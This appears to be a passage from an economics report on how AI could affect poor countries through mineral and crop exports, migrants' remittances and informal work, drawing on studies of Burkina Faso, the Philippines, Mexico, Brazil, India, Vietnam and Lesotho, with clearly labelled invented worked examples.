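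Chile's nitrate exports stayed high for years, partly because the First World War increased demand for explosives. But Germany, cut off from Chilean supplies, built more ammonia plants, and other countries followed. By the early 1930s, cheap synthetic nitrogen and the Depression had ruined the industry, and tens of thousands of miners had lost their jobs.

Rubber growers did well despite competition from a synthetic substitute. When Japan occupied most of the plantations in South-East Asia in 1942, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry that produced more than 700,000 tonnes a year by 1944. Synthetic rubber overtook natural rubber in the 1960s. Although natural rubber's share of the market fell by about half, its production has grown from about 2 million tonnes in 1960 to about 14 million today, because the world uses far more tyres and those for aircraft and heavy trucks still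 need natural rubber.

Copper looks more like rubber, because substitutes can replace only some of it. Aluminium conducts electricity only 60 per cent as well, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), so aluminium cables have to be thicker. That is acceptable for overhead power lines but not in a crowded data centre. Optical fibre is replacing copper in the cables between racks of servers, but this saves only 4 to 5 of the 30 to 40 tonnes of copper used per megawatt of capacity.

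Cobalt is at greater risk, because manufacturers already make many batteries without it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), the largest producer, has limited its exports with a quota. The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains* reports a projected shortage as a result. A higher price helps the DRC now but gives battery makers another reason to avoid cobalt. Chile's export tax had a similar drawback.

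AI could shorten the time exporters have before a substitute replaces their mineral. About 20 years passed between Haber's demonstration and the collapse of Chile's industry. A copper mine takes around 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to *Acid test*, an article on the trade news site Mining.com. If AI helps chemists develop substitutes in five years instead of 20, a country could borrow to open a mine and lose its buyers to a substitute before production starts.

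### How much electricity and copper AI needs

Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) web page *Artificial intelligence*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects their use to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world total.

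Estimates for copper vary more. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* quotes an IEA forecast that data centres will need 512,000 tonnes in 2030. S&P Global expects 1.8 million tonnes that year. It assumes that power shortages won't delay construction, and it counts duplicate backup equipment that some other estimates leave out. Mining companies and Google supported its study, and miners benefit when people believe copper will be scarce.

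| Estimate for data centres | Amount | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 (IEA) | 485 TWh | 1.5% |
| Electricity, 2030 (IEA) | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| Copper, 2025 (S&P Global) | 1.1 million tonnes | 4% |
| Copper, 2030 (IEA, quoted by The Oregon Group) | 0.5 million tonnes | 2% of 2024 demand |
| Copper, 2040 (S&P Global) | 2.5 million tonnes | 6% |

Even a small increase in demand can raise the copper price if mines can't increase output quickly. The percentage rise in price is roughly the percentage rise in demand divided by the sum of two elasticities, which are the percentages by which supply grows and use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. S&P Global forecasts that data centres will use 0.7 million tonnes more copper in 2030 than in 2025, an increase equal to 2.5 per cent of world demand. With invented elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.2 for use, the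 price would rise by about 8 per cent. With elasticities of 1 and 0.5, also invented but plausible once new mines had opened, it would rise by less than 2 per cent. Supply does respond slowly when a mine takes 17 years to develop.

Capable robots could add much more to copper demand than data centres. A humanoid robot contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper. S&P Global calculates that reaching a billion of them by 2040 would take about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year by then, or 6 per cent of today's demand. Reaching 10 billion would take 16.5 million tonnes a year, more than half of today's demand. The 10 billion figure comes from very optimistic public predictions, but copper exporters could gain a lot if robots spread that widely.

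Energy exporters have less to gain. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The effect is small because most of that growth would be in rich countries' office-based services, which use little energy. Known uses of AI could also save about 3 per cent of the energy the world consumes if companies adopted them widely, which could roughly cancel out the increase. Share prices since ChatGPT's release are consistent with this, with gains linked to AI for makers of turbines and electrical equipment but not for the energy sector as a whole.

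### What moved prices in 2026

Commodity prices will be 23 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025, and energy prices 32 per cent higher, according to the World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026). MarineLink's *World Bank* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the war in the Middle East, disrupted grain shipments in the Black Sea and investors' demand for gold. Investment in data centres surged at the same time, but the article does not list AI among the main causes.

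AI is more likely to have caused some of the rise in the price of copper, which exceeded $14,000 a tonne in May, but supply problems seem more important. *Acid test* reports that accidents and other disruptions at mines removed 1.5 million tonnes of copper from supply in 2025. S&P Global estimates that data centres used less than that in the same year. The World Bank's *Metal prices surge as supply pressures intensify* lists data centres among several sources of demand, along with electric cars, power grids and weapons. Together they partly made up for weak construction in China.

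Rising costs can reduce what exporters gain from high prices. Almost 45 per cent of the DRC's copper production uses sulphuric acid to dissolve the metal out of the ore, and the war has made acid scarce. Acid normally accounts for about 20 per cent of costs at the plants that use it, so a doubling of its price would raise their total costs by about a fifth.

### Minerals, oil and crops

Exporters of different commodities fared very differently in 2026. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2026) reports that Brent crude oil rose from $72 to $118 a barrel in March, and that base metals cost 29 per cent more in the first quarter than a year earlier. Coffee and cocoa prices fell sharply because earlier shortages were easing. The price of urea, a common fertilizer, rose by more than 50 per cent in March. A country that exports coffee and imports fuel and fertilizer therefore received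 lower prices for its exports and paid higher prices for its imports.

Among commodity exporters, those that sell minerals probably have the best prospects, but it depends on the mineral. Data centres could need up to 10 per cent of today's gallium supply in 2030, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). But China does 95 per cent of the refining, so little of the gain would reach poor countries. Copper is more promising for them. The IEA now expects more copper to be mined in 2035 than it did a year earlier, and the DRC and Zambia together account for almost 650,000 tonnes of the increase.

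Oil exporters are in the most danger in the long run. Data centres run on electricity, and the IEA expects renewables and natural gas to meet most of their extra demand. That could help some gas exporters but does little for oil exporters. If AI also leads to better batteries, drivers will need less petrol. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the consequences could be dire for oil exporters that import their food.

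Crop exporters would gain little from growth that mainly makes rich people richer. If each 1 per cent rise in income leads coffee drinkers to buy 0.2 per cent more coffee, a doubling of their incomes would lead them to buy only 15 per cent more. Better farming advice could easily raise the world's harvest by that much, and prices might then fall. Growth in poor countries would raise demand for food more, because people there still spend much of any extra income on it. AI could also help companies develop substitutes for coffee or cocoa, as chemists did long ago for vanilla.

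Coffee and cocoa are among the commodities AI is least likely to make more valuable, yet they pay informal households most directly, because millions of small farmers sell these crops themselves. AI is more likely to raise the value of copper, but most copper comes from large mines with few workers.

### Who gets the money from a mine

Burkina Faso is a good place to study how mining income reaches households because it has both artisanal mines, where people dig with simple tools, and large industrial ones. The world gold price roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2014. Eight industrial mines opened between 2007 and 2014, and gold's share of the country's exports rose from 2 to 55 per cent.

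*The Gold Digger and the Machine* (Bazillier and Girard, 2018) uses four national household surveys from this period to compare households close to artisanal mines with those farther away as the gold price changed. A 1 per cent rise in the price increased consumption near the mines by 0.15 per cent, so a doubling would increase it by about 11 per cent. High prices added about 5 euro cents a day to each person's consumption there, compared with average consumption of 50 cents a day per person across the surveys.

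The gain went mainly to households in farming, trade and services, who could mine gold in the dry season or sell food and other goods to miners. About 640,000 people worked as artisanal miners in 2014, and roughly 3.2 million, or 18 per cent of the population, depended on them. Artisanal mining also brings serious harms that a measure of consumption leaves out, including accidents, damaged forests and, in some countries, armed conflict.

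When an industrial mine opened, consumption nearby didn't change. These mines extract far more gold but need few workers, buy little locally and fence off land where people used to dig. In 2015, after a protest by residents of Karma, a fire destroyed equipment worth €3 million to €6 million at a mine under construction there.

The result isn't universal. Bazillier and Girard cite research by Aragón and Rud, who found that Peru's largest gold mine raised incomes nearby when it bought more from local suppliers. Peru has a wider range of businesses that can supply a mine, and the mine was expanding rather than opening. AI could weaken this local benefit by letting mines employ fewer people, since workers' wages support nearby shops and food stalls.

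But the state collects much more from industrial mines. In 2014 it received 19 per cent of the value of their output, compared with 5 per cent of what artisanal miners declared. In 2016 industrial mines paid €290 million into the national budget, according to the research blog GlobalDev. Divided equally among about 18 million people, that would be a little over 4 cents a day each, almost as much as people near artisanal mines gained from high gold prices. Industrial mining could therefore help many more households, but only if the government spends the money on them.

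Only a very large price rise would replace a lost export wage this way. Suppose a country of 20 million people exports 800,000 tonnes of copper a year at $13,000 a tonne, and demand from data centres raises the price by 8 per cent. If the state collects 19 per cent of the extra revenue and shares it equally, the family of five with the maize field and the market stall gets about $3 a month. It lost $45 a month when the daughter's claims job disappeared. Even if the copper price doubled, the family would get only about $41 a month. A tax on profits could bring in more, because mining costs usually rise less than the price.

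### How a mining boom can hurt other exporters

A mineral boom brings in foreign currency. Copper is Zambia's largest export, and Zambia Monitor's *Copper prices surge as global demand boosts Zambia's export earnings* (2026) describes how higher prices add to reserves and make dollars easier to get. That helps a country pay for imported medicine and fuel. But when mining companies and the government exchange their dollars for local money, the local currency tends to rise, and other exporters earn less local money for each dollar of sales. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effect of natural gas exports on Dutch manufacturing.

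Suppose a dollar buys 20 units of local currency. A flower grower earns $1,000 a month from exports, or 20,000 units, and spends 16,000 on local wages and other costs, leaving a profit of 4,000. A copper boom then strengthens the currency to 17 units per dollar. The grower sells just as many flowers, but the $1,000 is now worth only 17,000 units, so the profit falls to 1,000. If the government also spends its copper revenue on construction, builders' wages rise and the grower may have to pay more to keep workers. The boom could therefore force the farm to close, even though it makes the country richer on average.

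Jobs lost during a commodity boom may not return when it ends, because by then buyers have found other suppliers and workers have lost their skills. A government can limit the damage by keeping some of its dollar revenue abroad and spending it gradually. Saving the money is hard to defend to voters who need clinics now, but it also leaves funds for years when prices are low. The World Bank expects commodity prices to fall by 7 per cent in 2027.

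A stronger currency has mixed effects on informal households. If imports became 15 per cent cheaper, the family in the village would save about $5.50 a month on the imports it already buys, but cheaper imported grain could cut its earnings from surplus crops by about $2. The family would be slightly better off, provided the daughter kept her job. But a copper boom could close a claims office that, like the flower grower, earns dollars and pays its staff in local currency, even if AI never became able to process claims.

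## Whether migrants keep their jobs and remittances keep flowing

Besides exports, many poor countries depend on the wages their migrants earn abroad. AI that can only do office work threatens few of these migrants' jobs directly, because many of them work in construction, cleaning or care. Capable robots would threaten most migrants' jobs.

### How much money migrants send

Low- and middle-income countries received $653 billion in remittances in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, puts the 2025 total at $728.6 billion. allAfrica (2026) compares this with $174.3 billion of aid, which had fallen by 23 per cent in a year, and about $379 billion of net foreign investment. Remittances therefore exceeded aid and net foreign investment combined. In the countries poor enough to qualify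 for the World Bank's cheapest loans, remittances were $189 billion in 2024 and foreign investment was $66.3 billion, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*.

India receives the most money in remittances, but smaller countries depend on them far more, according to Lumistats' *Remittances Received by Country*, which republishes World Bank data.

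| Country | Remittances as a share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 57.7% |
| Tonga | 39.3% |
| Nepal | 32.3% |
| Honduras | 30.1% |
| El Salvador | 27.5% |
| Philippines | 8.5% |
| India | 3.8% |
| Malawi | 2.0% |
| Zambia | 1.4% |

Tajikistan's figure may not be reliable, because it is a big jump from the 48 per cent that Marginal Revolution's *Tajikistan fact of the day* (2026) gives for 2024. Most of the money comes from workers in Russia, so how soon Russian building firms automate matters more to Tajik families than how soon American ones do. Malawi and Zambia have much less to lose from a fall in remittances, although official figures miss cash that migrants carry home.

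### From a wage abroad to a family's budget

The amount that reaches a country's households is

number of migrants × average earnings × share sent × exchange rate

minus fees. IFAD estimates that 220 million people send money home, typically $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). Remittances grew by 94 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while the number of migrants grew by 28 per cent, so the average migrant sent about 52 per cent more dollars. American prices rose by about a third over the same period, which leaves a real increase of roughly an eighth.

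AI could change any of these terms. In an invented example, a migrant drives a taxi in a Gulf city and sends home whatever is left after rent and food. Driverless taxis then push fares down, and his earnings fall by a fifth.

| Per month | Before | Earnings fall 20% | He also spends $100 less on himself | The home currency also weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $1,200 | $960 | $960 | $960 |
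| Living costs abroad | $850 | $850 | $750 | $750 |
| Money sent | $350 | $110 | $210 | $210 |
| Left after a 6% fee | $329 | $103 | $197 | $197 |
| Local currency per dollar | 20 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Family receives, in local currency | 6,580 | 2,068 | 3,948 | 4,343 |

If a migrant's earnings fall by 20 per cent and he doesn't cut his own spending, the money he sends his family falls by 69 per cent, because his rent stays the same. If he spends less on himself, it falls by 40 per cent. If many migrants lose income at once, fewer dollars enter their home country and its currency may weaken. Each dollar would then buy more local food, but imported fertilizer would become more expensive.

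Migrants can also protect their families for a while by working longer or using their savings. Many in the United States did both in 2025, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026), but by 2026 they had used up some of those savings. Remittances can therefore hold up for a year or so after migrants' prospects worsen.

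### Which migrants AI could replace

*International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment*, by the economist Dean Yang, gives the occupations of 1,832 Filipinos working abroad in 1997. Production workers, a category that usually includes builders and drivers, made up 31 per cent, and domestic servants another 31 per cent. Ships' crews made up 12 per cent and other service workers 10 per cent. Only 15 per cent had professional, technical or clerical jobs. AI that could do only office work would have threatened at most about that 15 per cent, while capable robots could have threatened nearly everyone. The figures are old and cover one country, whose migrants have since become better educated.

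The table below gives the likely effects on today's migrants. It rests on what each job involves, not on measured job losses.

| Migrants' work | AI that can only do office work | AI with capable robots |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fewer jobs | Fewer jobs |
| Nursing | Less paperwork, more demand for bedside care | Lifting, washing and fetching at risk |
| Care of children and old people | Probably scarcer and better paid | At risk, unless families insist on a person |
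| Domestic work | Depends on employers' incomes | Cleaning and laundry at risk |
| Construction | Probably scarcer and better paid | At risk, starting with standardized work |
| Driving | At risk from self-driving vehicles | At risk |

Software engineers account for a larger share of remittances than of migrants. If 10 of every 100 migrants are engineers who each send $1,000 a month, and the other 90 each send $300, the engineers provide 27 per cent of the money. But a software engineer's family is less likely to depend on subsistence farming than a builder's.

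Drivers could lose work long before builders do, because automating driving doesn't require robotic hands. Companies already run driverless taxis in several American and Chinese cities and in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates was the second-largest source of remittances in 2024, at $58 billion, after the United States at $103 billion. Low pay gives drivers in the Gulf some protection. If two drivers who each earn $1,200 a month share a taxi, replacing them saves money only if the self-driving equipment costs less than $28,800 a year. For two American drivers who each earn $3,500 a month, the limit is $84,000.

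### Competition from people who lose office jobs

AI that can do only office work could raise migrants' pay. If it makes rich countries richer, people there will want more houses, meals and care, while the number of people who can provide them stays about the same. Korinek and Stiglitz's model gives a similar result when AI acts like extra skilled labour.

But displaced office workers also compete for manual jobs, which pushes manual wages down. Suppose a rich country has 60 office workers for every 40 manual workers, and AI displaces 15 of the office workers, 5 of whom take manual jobs. The supply of manual workers rises by 12.5 per cent. Suppose also that each 1 per cent rise in the wage reduces the manual work employers want by 1 per cent. If employers want 20 per cent more manual work at the old wage, manual wages rise by roughly 7.5 per cent. If they want only 5 per cent more, wages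 fall by about the same amount.

Demand may be weakest for domestic work, since the people who hire nannies and cleaners are often office workers, whose own jobs AI could threaten. Construction is probably safer from competition by displaced office workers, because a 55-year-old accountant is unlikely to become a roofer. But displaced office workers could vote for a party that promises to admit fewer foreign workers, and migrants could then lose their places even if employers still wanted them.

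Capable robots would reverse any gain in pay. The higher wages that make migration worthwhile also give employers a reason to automate. In the United States, the sewing robot in the earlier example pays for itself once each worker it replaces costs more than about $10,500 a year. A robot with the same costs in an American warehouse would cost much less than employing a migrant at $30,000.

### When migrants' incomes changed suddenly

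Families with ambitious members may both send more migrants and invest more, so comparing families with and without remittances can mislead. Yang avoided this problem by following the same Filipino households before and after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which changed the value of migrants' wages almost at random. Filipinos worked in dozens of countries. Within about a year, the US dollar and the main Gulf currencies rose by roughly 50 per cent against the Philippine peso and the Japanese yen rose by 32 per cent, while South Korea's currency fell by 4 per cent.

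When a migrant's currency bought 10 per cent more pesos, the family received about 6 per cent more pesos, so migrants sent slightly less in foreign currency and kept part of the gain. The families' consumption hardly changed, but they spent more on education, their children worked less, and they were more likely to start businesses that need some capital, such as transport services. A fall in migrants' earnings could therefore harm schooling and small businesses even if families kept eating as well as before.

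A better exchange rate also encouraged migrants to stay abroad. Yang (2006), in *Why Do Migrants Return to Poor Countries?*, found that a 10 per cent improvement lowered the share who returned within 12 months by 1.4 percentage points. If lower pay has the opposite effect, AI that cuts migrants' wages could reduce both the number working abroad and the amount each one sends home.

The long-run effects were much larger. In *Abundance from Abroad*, Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues (2026) used the same crisis to compare 74 Philippine provinces. For each province, they multiplied migrant income per resident from each country by the change in that country's exchange rate, then added up the results. Bulacan's migrants in Japan, for example, earned 3,540 pesos per resident of the province, while Leyte's earned 332. The yen's 32 per cent rise was therefore worth 1,133 pesos per resident in Bulacan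 and 106 in Leyte. The researchers controlled for total migrant income, so the comparison doesn't simply reflect how many migrants each province had.

Each peso of initial gain had grown more than sixfold 12 to 18 years later, as more people migrated and found better-paid jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in the initial gain raised migrant income by 13.9 per cent and income earned inside the province by 6.5 per cent. Because income earned inside the province was much larger to begin with, it accounted for three-quarters of the total gain. More people also went to college, which explains about a fifth of the gain.

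If this process also works in reverse, most of the harm from a lasting loss of jobs abroad would come years later, and it would mostly affect incomes at home. The process may not fully reverse, since a family that has already paid for a degree or a minibus keeps it. But even AI that could do only office work might weaken the process, because part of the gain came from graduates who found skilled work abroad. If AI did that work, families would have less reason to pay for college.

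### A recession that crossed the border

The closest parallel to AI taking migrants' jobs is the American recession of 2007 to 2009. In *The International Transmission of Local Economic Shocks Through Migrant Networks*, Caballero, Cadena and Kovak (2023) studied 866 Mexican municipalities. They used identity cards issued by Mexican consulates to find out which American cities each municipality's migrants lived in. Within each Mexican state, they then compared municipalities whose migrants had happened to settle in cities with large job losses to those whose migrants had settled in cities with small ones.

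On average, the equivalent of a quarter of a municipality's population lived in the United States. The researchers compared municipalities near the top and bottom of the range of American job losses, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. With their estimated coefficient of 0.47, the share of households receiving remittances fell by

0.47 × 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.009

or about 0.9 percentage points more in the harder-hit places. That is a large drop, because only about 5 per cent of households in the less affected municipalities received any. The census question didn't cover amounts, so the estimate misses families who still received money but got less of it.

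Over five years, the working-age population grew by about 2 percentage points more in the harder-hit places, because migrants came home and others never left. Women's employment rate rose by 1.1 points more, probably because women took jobs to replace lost income. Men's employment rate didn't change. School attendance among children aged 6 to 12 grew by 0.4 points less.

Average wages did not fall, perhaps because returning migrants brought savings and spent them locally. This is only mildly reassuring for poorer countries. The wage data cover formal businesses outside farming, which employ few people in a low-income country. The recession was also temporary and spared some American cities, where migrants could look for other work. A robot that can lay bricks in Phoenix can also lay them in Chicago, and the building jobs it replaced would not return when the economy recovered.

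### Deportations, exchange rates and a new tax

American immigration policy is already changing remittances, which makes any effect of AI harder to see. The Mexican migrant labour force in the United States was 730,000 smaller in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. The Inter-American Dialogue, a research organization in Washington, expects the number of people sending money to Latin America to keep falling this year, mainly because of lower migration and more deportations (Inter-American Dialogue, 2026).

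Yet remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean have kept growing. They rose by 7.3 per cent in 2025, and were 5.7 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Fear of deportation led some migrants to send their savings home early. Dollar totals can also overstate the growth in what families receive. Remittances to Mexico rose by 2.6 per cent in dollars in early 2026, but the peso had gained 15 per cent against the dollar since January 2025, so Mexican families probably received fewer pesos.

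Since January 2026, the United States has also charged a 1 per cent tax on remittances when the sender pays with cash, a money order or something similar (IRS, 2026). On a $350 transfer, the tax is $3.50. Cash services charge about 7 per cent on average and digital ones about 4 per cent, so a migrant who switches to a digital service avoids the tax and saves about $10.50 in fees. The Inter-American Development Bank sees no significant effect on remittances so far. Even for someone who can't switch, the tax is far smaller than the taxi driver's loss of earnings.

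Little of the evidence here is directly about AI. The bank attributes recent remittances to migrants' employment and savings and to exchange rates, and doesn't mention AI. The studies of the Philippines and Mexico show how a loss of income abroad would spread, but they examine shocks that happened long before today's AI.

Researchers could separate the causes by comparing occupations. Deportations depend on migrants' legal status, the tax applies only to certain payments from the United States, and a change in the exchange rate affects everyone who sends money between the same two countries. AI should affect software engineers and taxi drivers before it affects roofers from the same country with the same legal status. Researchers could test this in cities that allowed driverless taxis early, if they knew where the drivers' families lived. But remittance statistics seldom record the sender's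 occupation, and *The Geography of Remittances* (Clemens, 2026) warns that information on these flows has worsened in recent years.

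## What happens to informal and subsistence households when export jobs disappear

Most people who lose an export job in a poor country turn to informal or subsistence work, such as selling food, driving a motorcycle taxi or helping on a relative's land. Some economists see this work as a buffer because it gives people some income. Others think it mainly spreads the loss, because more sellers share the same customers. The Center for Global Development is closer to the second view, arguing that when a protected minority has formal jobs, the informal majority absorbs every shock "without a floor".

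### Twenty-five new food sellers

In the earlier example, the daughter lost her job processing claims and then earned $80 a month selling meals. That figure depends on few others doing the same. Suppose instead that 25 clerks lose their jobs at once and all start selling meals in a neighbourhood that already has 100 food sellers. Those 100 sellers used to make a total of $8,000 a month after paying for ingredients.

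| Invented example | Sellers | Earnings of all sellers | Earnings per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 100 | $8,000 | $80 |
| 25 clerks join, customers spend the same | 125 | $8,000 | $64 |
| The clerks also stop buying lunch | 125 | $7,000 | $56 |
| The city keeps the clerks out | 100 | $7,000 | $70 |

If customers spend the same amount as before, each seller's earnings fall by a fifth. The 25 newcomers earn $1,600 between them, which is what the 100 existing sellers lose. Earnings fall further because the clerks used to be customers, and each brought the sellers $40 a month.

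Both views are right about this neighbourhood. Nobody is unemployed, and each former clerk has $56 a month that she would not have had if the city had kept her out. But the 100 existing sellers are 30 per cent poorer, although none of them ever worked for a foreign company. Informal work has shared out the remaining income without adding to it.

Real markets are usually more flexible. A newcomer might sell something new, or charge so little that people who used to cook at home start eating out. If the newcomers brought in an extra $1,000 a month, each seller would earn $64 instead of $56. How well the buffer works depends on whether local spending grows, stays the same or shrinks.

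### Brazil's tariff cuts

Brazil provides the most detailed evidence on what happens next. Between 1990 and 1995, it cut its average import tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent. Tariffs on farm products and minerals hardly changed, while those on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points. Brazilian workers lost jobs because of competition from imports rather than a fall in export orders, but the effect on a factory town is similar.

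Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, measured how hard the tariff cuts hit each of 405 regions. Suppose 60 per cent of a region's workers in traded industries farmed and 40 per cent made clothes. If the tariff on clothes fell by 30 percentage points and the tariff on farm goods didn't change, the region's tariff cut was roughly 12 points. They then used censuses from 1991, 2000 and 2010 to compare regions with large and small cuts. The results below are for a difference of 10 points, which is about the gap between the hardest-hit tenth of regions and the least affected tenth.

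By 2000, the share of working-age people without work had risen 3 percentage points more in the harder-hit regions. By 2010 that difference had disappeared, but the share in informal work had risen 5.3 points more there. Many people apparently spent years without a job before they settled for informal work, mostly self-employment. Few moved to regions that were doing better.

Informal work acted as a buffer, but a slow one. People would probably turn to it faster in a low-income country, where they have less saved to live on while they look for a job.

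The evidence is mixed on whether newcomers to informal work push down earnings there. Informal workers' earnings were about 4.3 per cent lower in the harder-hit regions by 2000, as one would expect if newcomers were competing for the same customers. By 2010 the difference was small and statistically insignificant, even though more people had moved into informal work. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that people who had become poorer switched to cheaper goods and services, which informal workers tend to supply. They couldn't test this because they had no data on what people bought.

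Despite that recovery, formal workers' earnings in harder-hit regions kept falling relative to those in other regions, and more people had moved from formal jobs to worse-paid informal ones. Across all workers, earnings in the harder-hit regions were still substantially lower in 2010.

The losses also spread to formal workers in shops, construction and other local services. Over two decades, those who started out in a harder-hit region spent 5.7 fewer months in formal jobs, while workers in the industries that faced imports spent about ten fewer. Some of the local service workers would normally have moved into factory jobs, but fewer were available. Compensation paid only to laid-off factory workers would miss these people and the 100 food sellers.

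Like Faber's study of Mexican towns, these comparisons leave out nationwide effects. *The Distributional Impacts of Trade*, a World Bank report, cites research that attributes Brazil's rise in informality between 1983 and 2002 much more to rising labour costs and stricter rules than to trade. This is compatible with the regional findings, because a national change in labour law affects every region and so doesn't show up in comparisons between them.

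### When the government enforces labour law

If informal work is a buffer, people should lose more jobs where the government makes informal work difficult. *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade* (Ulyssea and Ponczek, 2021) tests this in Brazil. Labour inspectors there travel by car, so firms far from a labour office are less likely to be inspected. The paper therefore measures enforcement by the driving distance to the nearest office that had opened before the tariff cuts.

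In regions that faced a large cut, again of about 10 points, informality rose by 10 percentage points where enforcement was very weak, and the share of people without work hardly changed. Where enforcement was strict, informality rose by only 3 points, but the share without work rose by 3.9 points. Less-skilled workers accounted for all of this difference.

Weak enforcement also helped some formal firms survive, probably because they could keep staff without registering them. An export factory may find it harder to keep unregistered staff if its foreign customers check how it treats its workers.

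Some evidence suggests that the extra jobs came with lower wages. Wages fell more where enforcement was weak, as in the example with the food sellers, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Labour offices are also not located at random, so remote areas might have responded differently for other reasons, although the results held up after accounting for each area's distance from the state capital and its earlier level of informality.

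In most low-income countries, enforcement is closer to the weak end of this range. The Brazilian results therefore suggest that losing export jobs there would lead to more informal work and lower earnings rather than mass unemployment.

### Rural India and Vietnam

India was much poorer than Brazil when it cut its tariffs after a financial crisis in 1991. Topalova (2010), in *Factor Immobility and Regional Impacts of Trade Liberalization*, compared districts in much the same way. Rural poverty fell across India in the 1990s, but it fell more slowly in districts where many people worked in industries that lost protection. An average-sized tariff cut left a rural district's poverty rate about 2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, which is equal to about 15 per cent of the country's fall in poverty during the decade.

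The poorest people were the worst affected, and few workers moved to other districts or industries. Losses were larger in states whose labour laws made it hard for firms to hire and dismiss workers, which fits the Brazilian finding that strict rules make it harder to adjust. Informal and farm work were available almost everywhere in rural India, but families still fell behind, because such work can keep people employed without protecting what they can afford to buy.

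In Vietnam, workers moved the other way, into formal firms, after a trade agreement took effect in December 2001. The agreement cut the average American tariff on Vietnamese goods from about 23 per cent to less than 3 per cent. *Export Markets and Labor Allocation in a Low-Income Country* (McCaig and Pavcnik, 2018) compared industries with large and small tariff cuts and found that the agreement raised the share of manufacturing workers in formal firms by 5 percentage points, with the largest moves among younger workers.

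If AI prevents similar export industries from growing elsewhere, young people there won't have this route into formal work. The Brazilian studies of displaced workers can't measure that loss.

### Lesotho's lost orders

Foreign orders can vanish quickly, as they did in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. Its garment industry grew after 2000 because the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) let it sell clothes in the United States tariff-free. At its peak, the industry employed more than 50,000 people, mostly women. In April 2025, the United States announced a 50 per cent tariff on goods from Lesotho, later reduced to 15 per cent. ETTV America (2026), a Chinese-language television network, reports that more than 10,000 people lost their jobs.

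The US Supreme Court struck down the original tariffs, and the government introduced replacements in February 2026. These expired on 29 July, restoring Lesotho's duty-free access, according to allAfrica's *Relief for Lesotho As U.S. Tariffs Expire* (2026). But the buyers who cancelled orders in 2025 had not returned by September, Ncube (2026) reports in *Lesotho's Garment Industry Wins a Reprieve as AGOA Runs to 2028*.

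One reason may be that buyers don't know how long the access will last. In July, allAfrica's *Relief for Lesotho as U.S. Court Strikes Down Trade Tariffs* (2026) gave AGOA's expiry date as the end of 2026, but Ncube gives the end of 2028. Even two years is a short time for a company that has already found a supplier elsewhere. If a temporary tariff can drive buyers away for longer than it lasts, a permanent fall in the cost of foreign robots would leave them even less reason to return.

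Lesotho also shows that informal work does not always absorb everybody who needs a job. Its unemployment rate has passed 30 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Why Lesotho's Remittance 'Safety Net' Was Never Really Its Own* (2026). The tariffs can't explain most of that, because unemployment was already around 30 per cent in mid-2025. That earlier rate suggests that the informal economy had little room for more people even before the factories closed.

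Households in Lesotho have lost a foreign source of income before. In 1987, money from men working in South African gold mines equalled 236 per cent of the country's GDP, which was possible because GDP counts only what people produce inside the country. The mines later employed far fewer people from Lesotho, and sewing jobs replaced some of the lost wages. A family that loses a garment wage now can't easily send someone back to the mines.

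The government wants more than 70,000 textile jobs by 2033 (Qhasho, 2026, *Govt targets 70 000 textile jobs by 2033*). It plans to depend less on the United States and to process more of the country's wool and mohair at home. Reaching that target would take the industry well above its previous peak, during a period when machines may become much better at handling cloth.

### A model with imported AI and informal workers

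None of these shocks involved AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* models the effects of cheaper imported AI on a country like those in Latin America, where about half of workers are informal. In the model, only formal firms use AI, which they combine with workers and machines to make goods that the country can trade. Informal workers use no machines and sell only to local customers.

Workers can switch freely between the two kinds of work, so both pay the same wage. For informal workers, that wage is

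*w* = *p* × 0.65 × *A* × *L*^(−0.35)

where *p* is the price of informal goods, *A* is productivity and *L* is the number of informal workers. The negative power means that each additional worker adds less than the one before. If the number of informal workers rises by 25 per cent, their output rises by only 16 per cent, so output per worker falls by 7.5 per cent.

The price falls too, because customers will buy the extra output only if it is cheaper. Under the model's main assumptions about customers, the price falls by about 14 per cent if people buy as many formal goods as before. Together, the two effects reduce the wage by 21 per cent, almost the same as the 20 per cent loss when 25 clerks joined 100 food sellers.

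But in the simulations, the wage rises. Cheaper AI makes formal firms more productive, which raises incomes in the country, and people spend some of the extra money on informal goods and services. For this extra spending to fully offset a 25 per cent increase in informal workers, purchases of formal goods would also have to rise by about 25 per cent.

Whether formal firms shed workers depends on how easily AI can replace them, measured by the same kind of elasticity that Alonso and colleagues use for robots. In the full model, formal employment falls only when this elasticity is above about 1.35, rather than 1 as one might expect, because firms that save money with AI also expand and invest in other machines. If customers switch easily from informal to formal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88. If they want the two in fairly fixed proportions, formal employment can fall at a lower elasticity,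 because the informal sector needs more workers to meet the extra demand for its goods.

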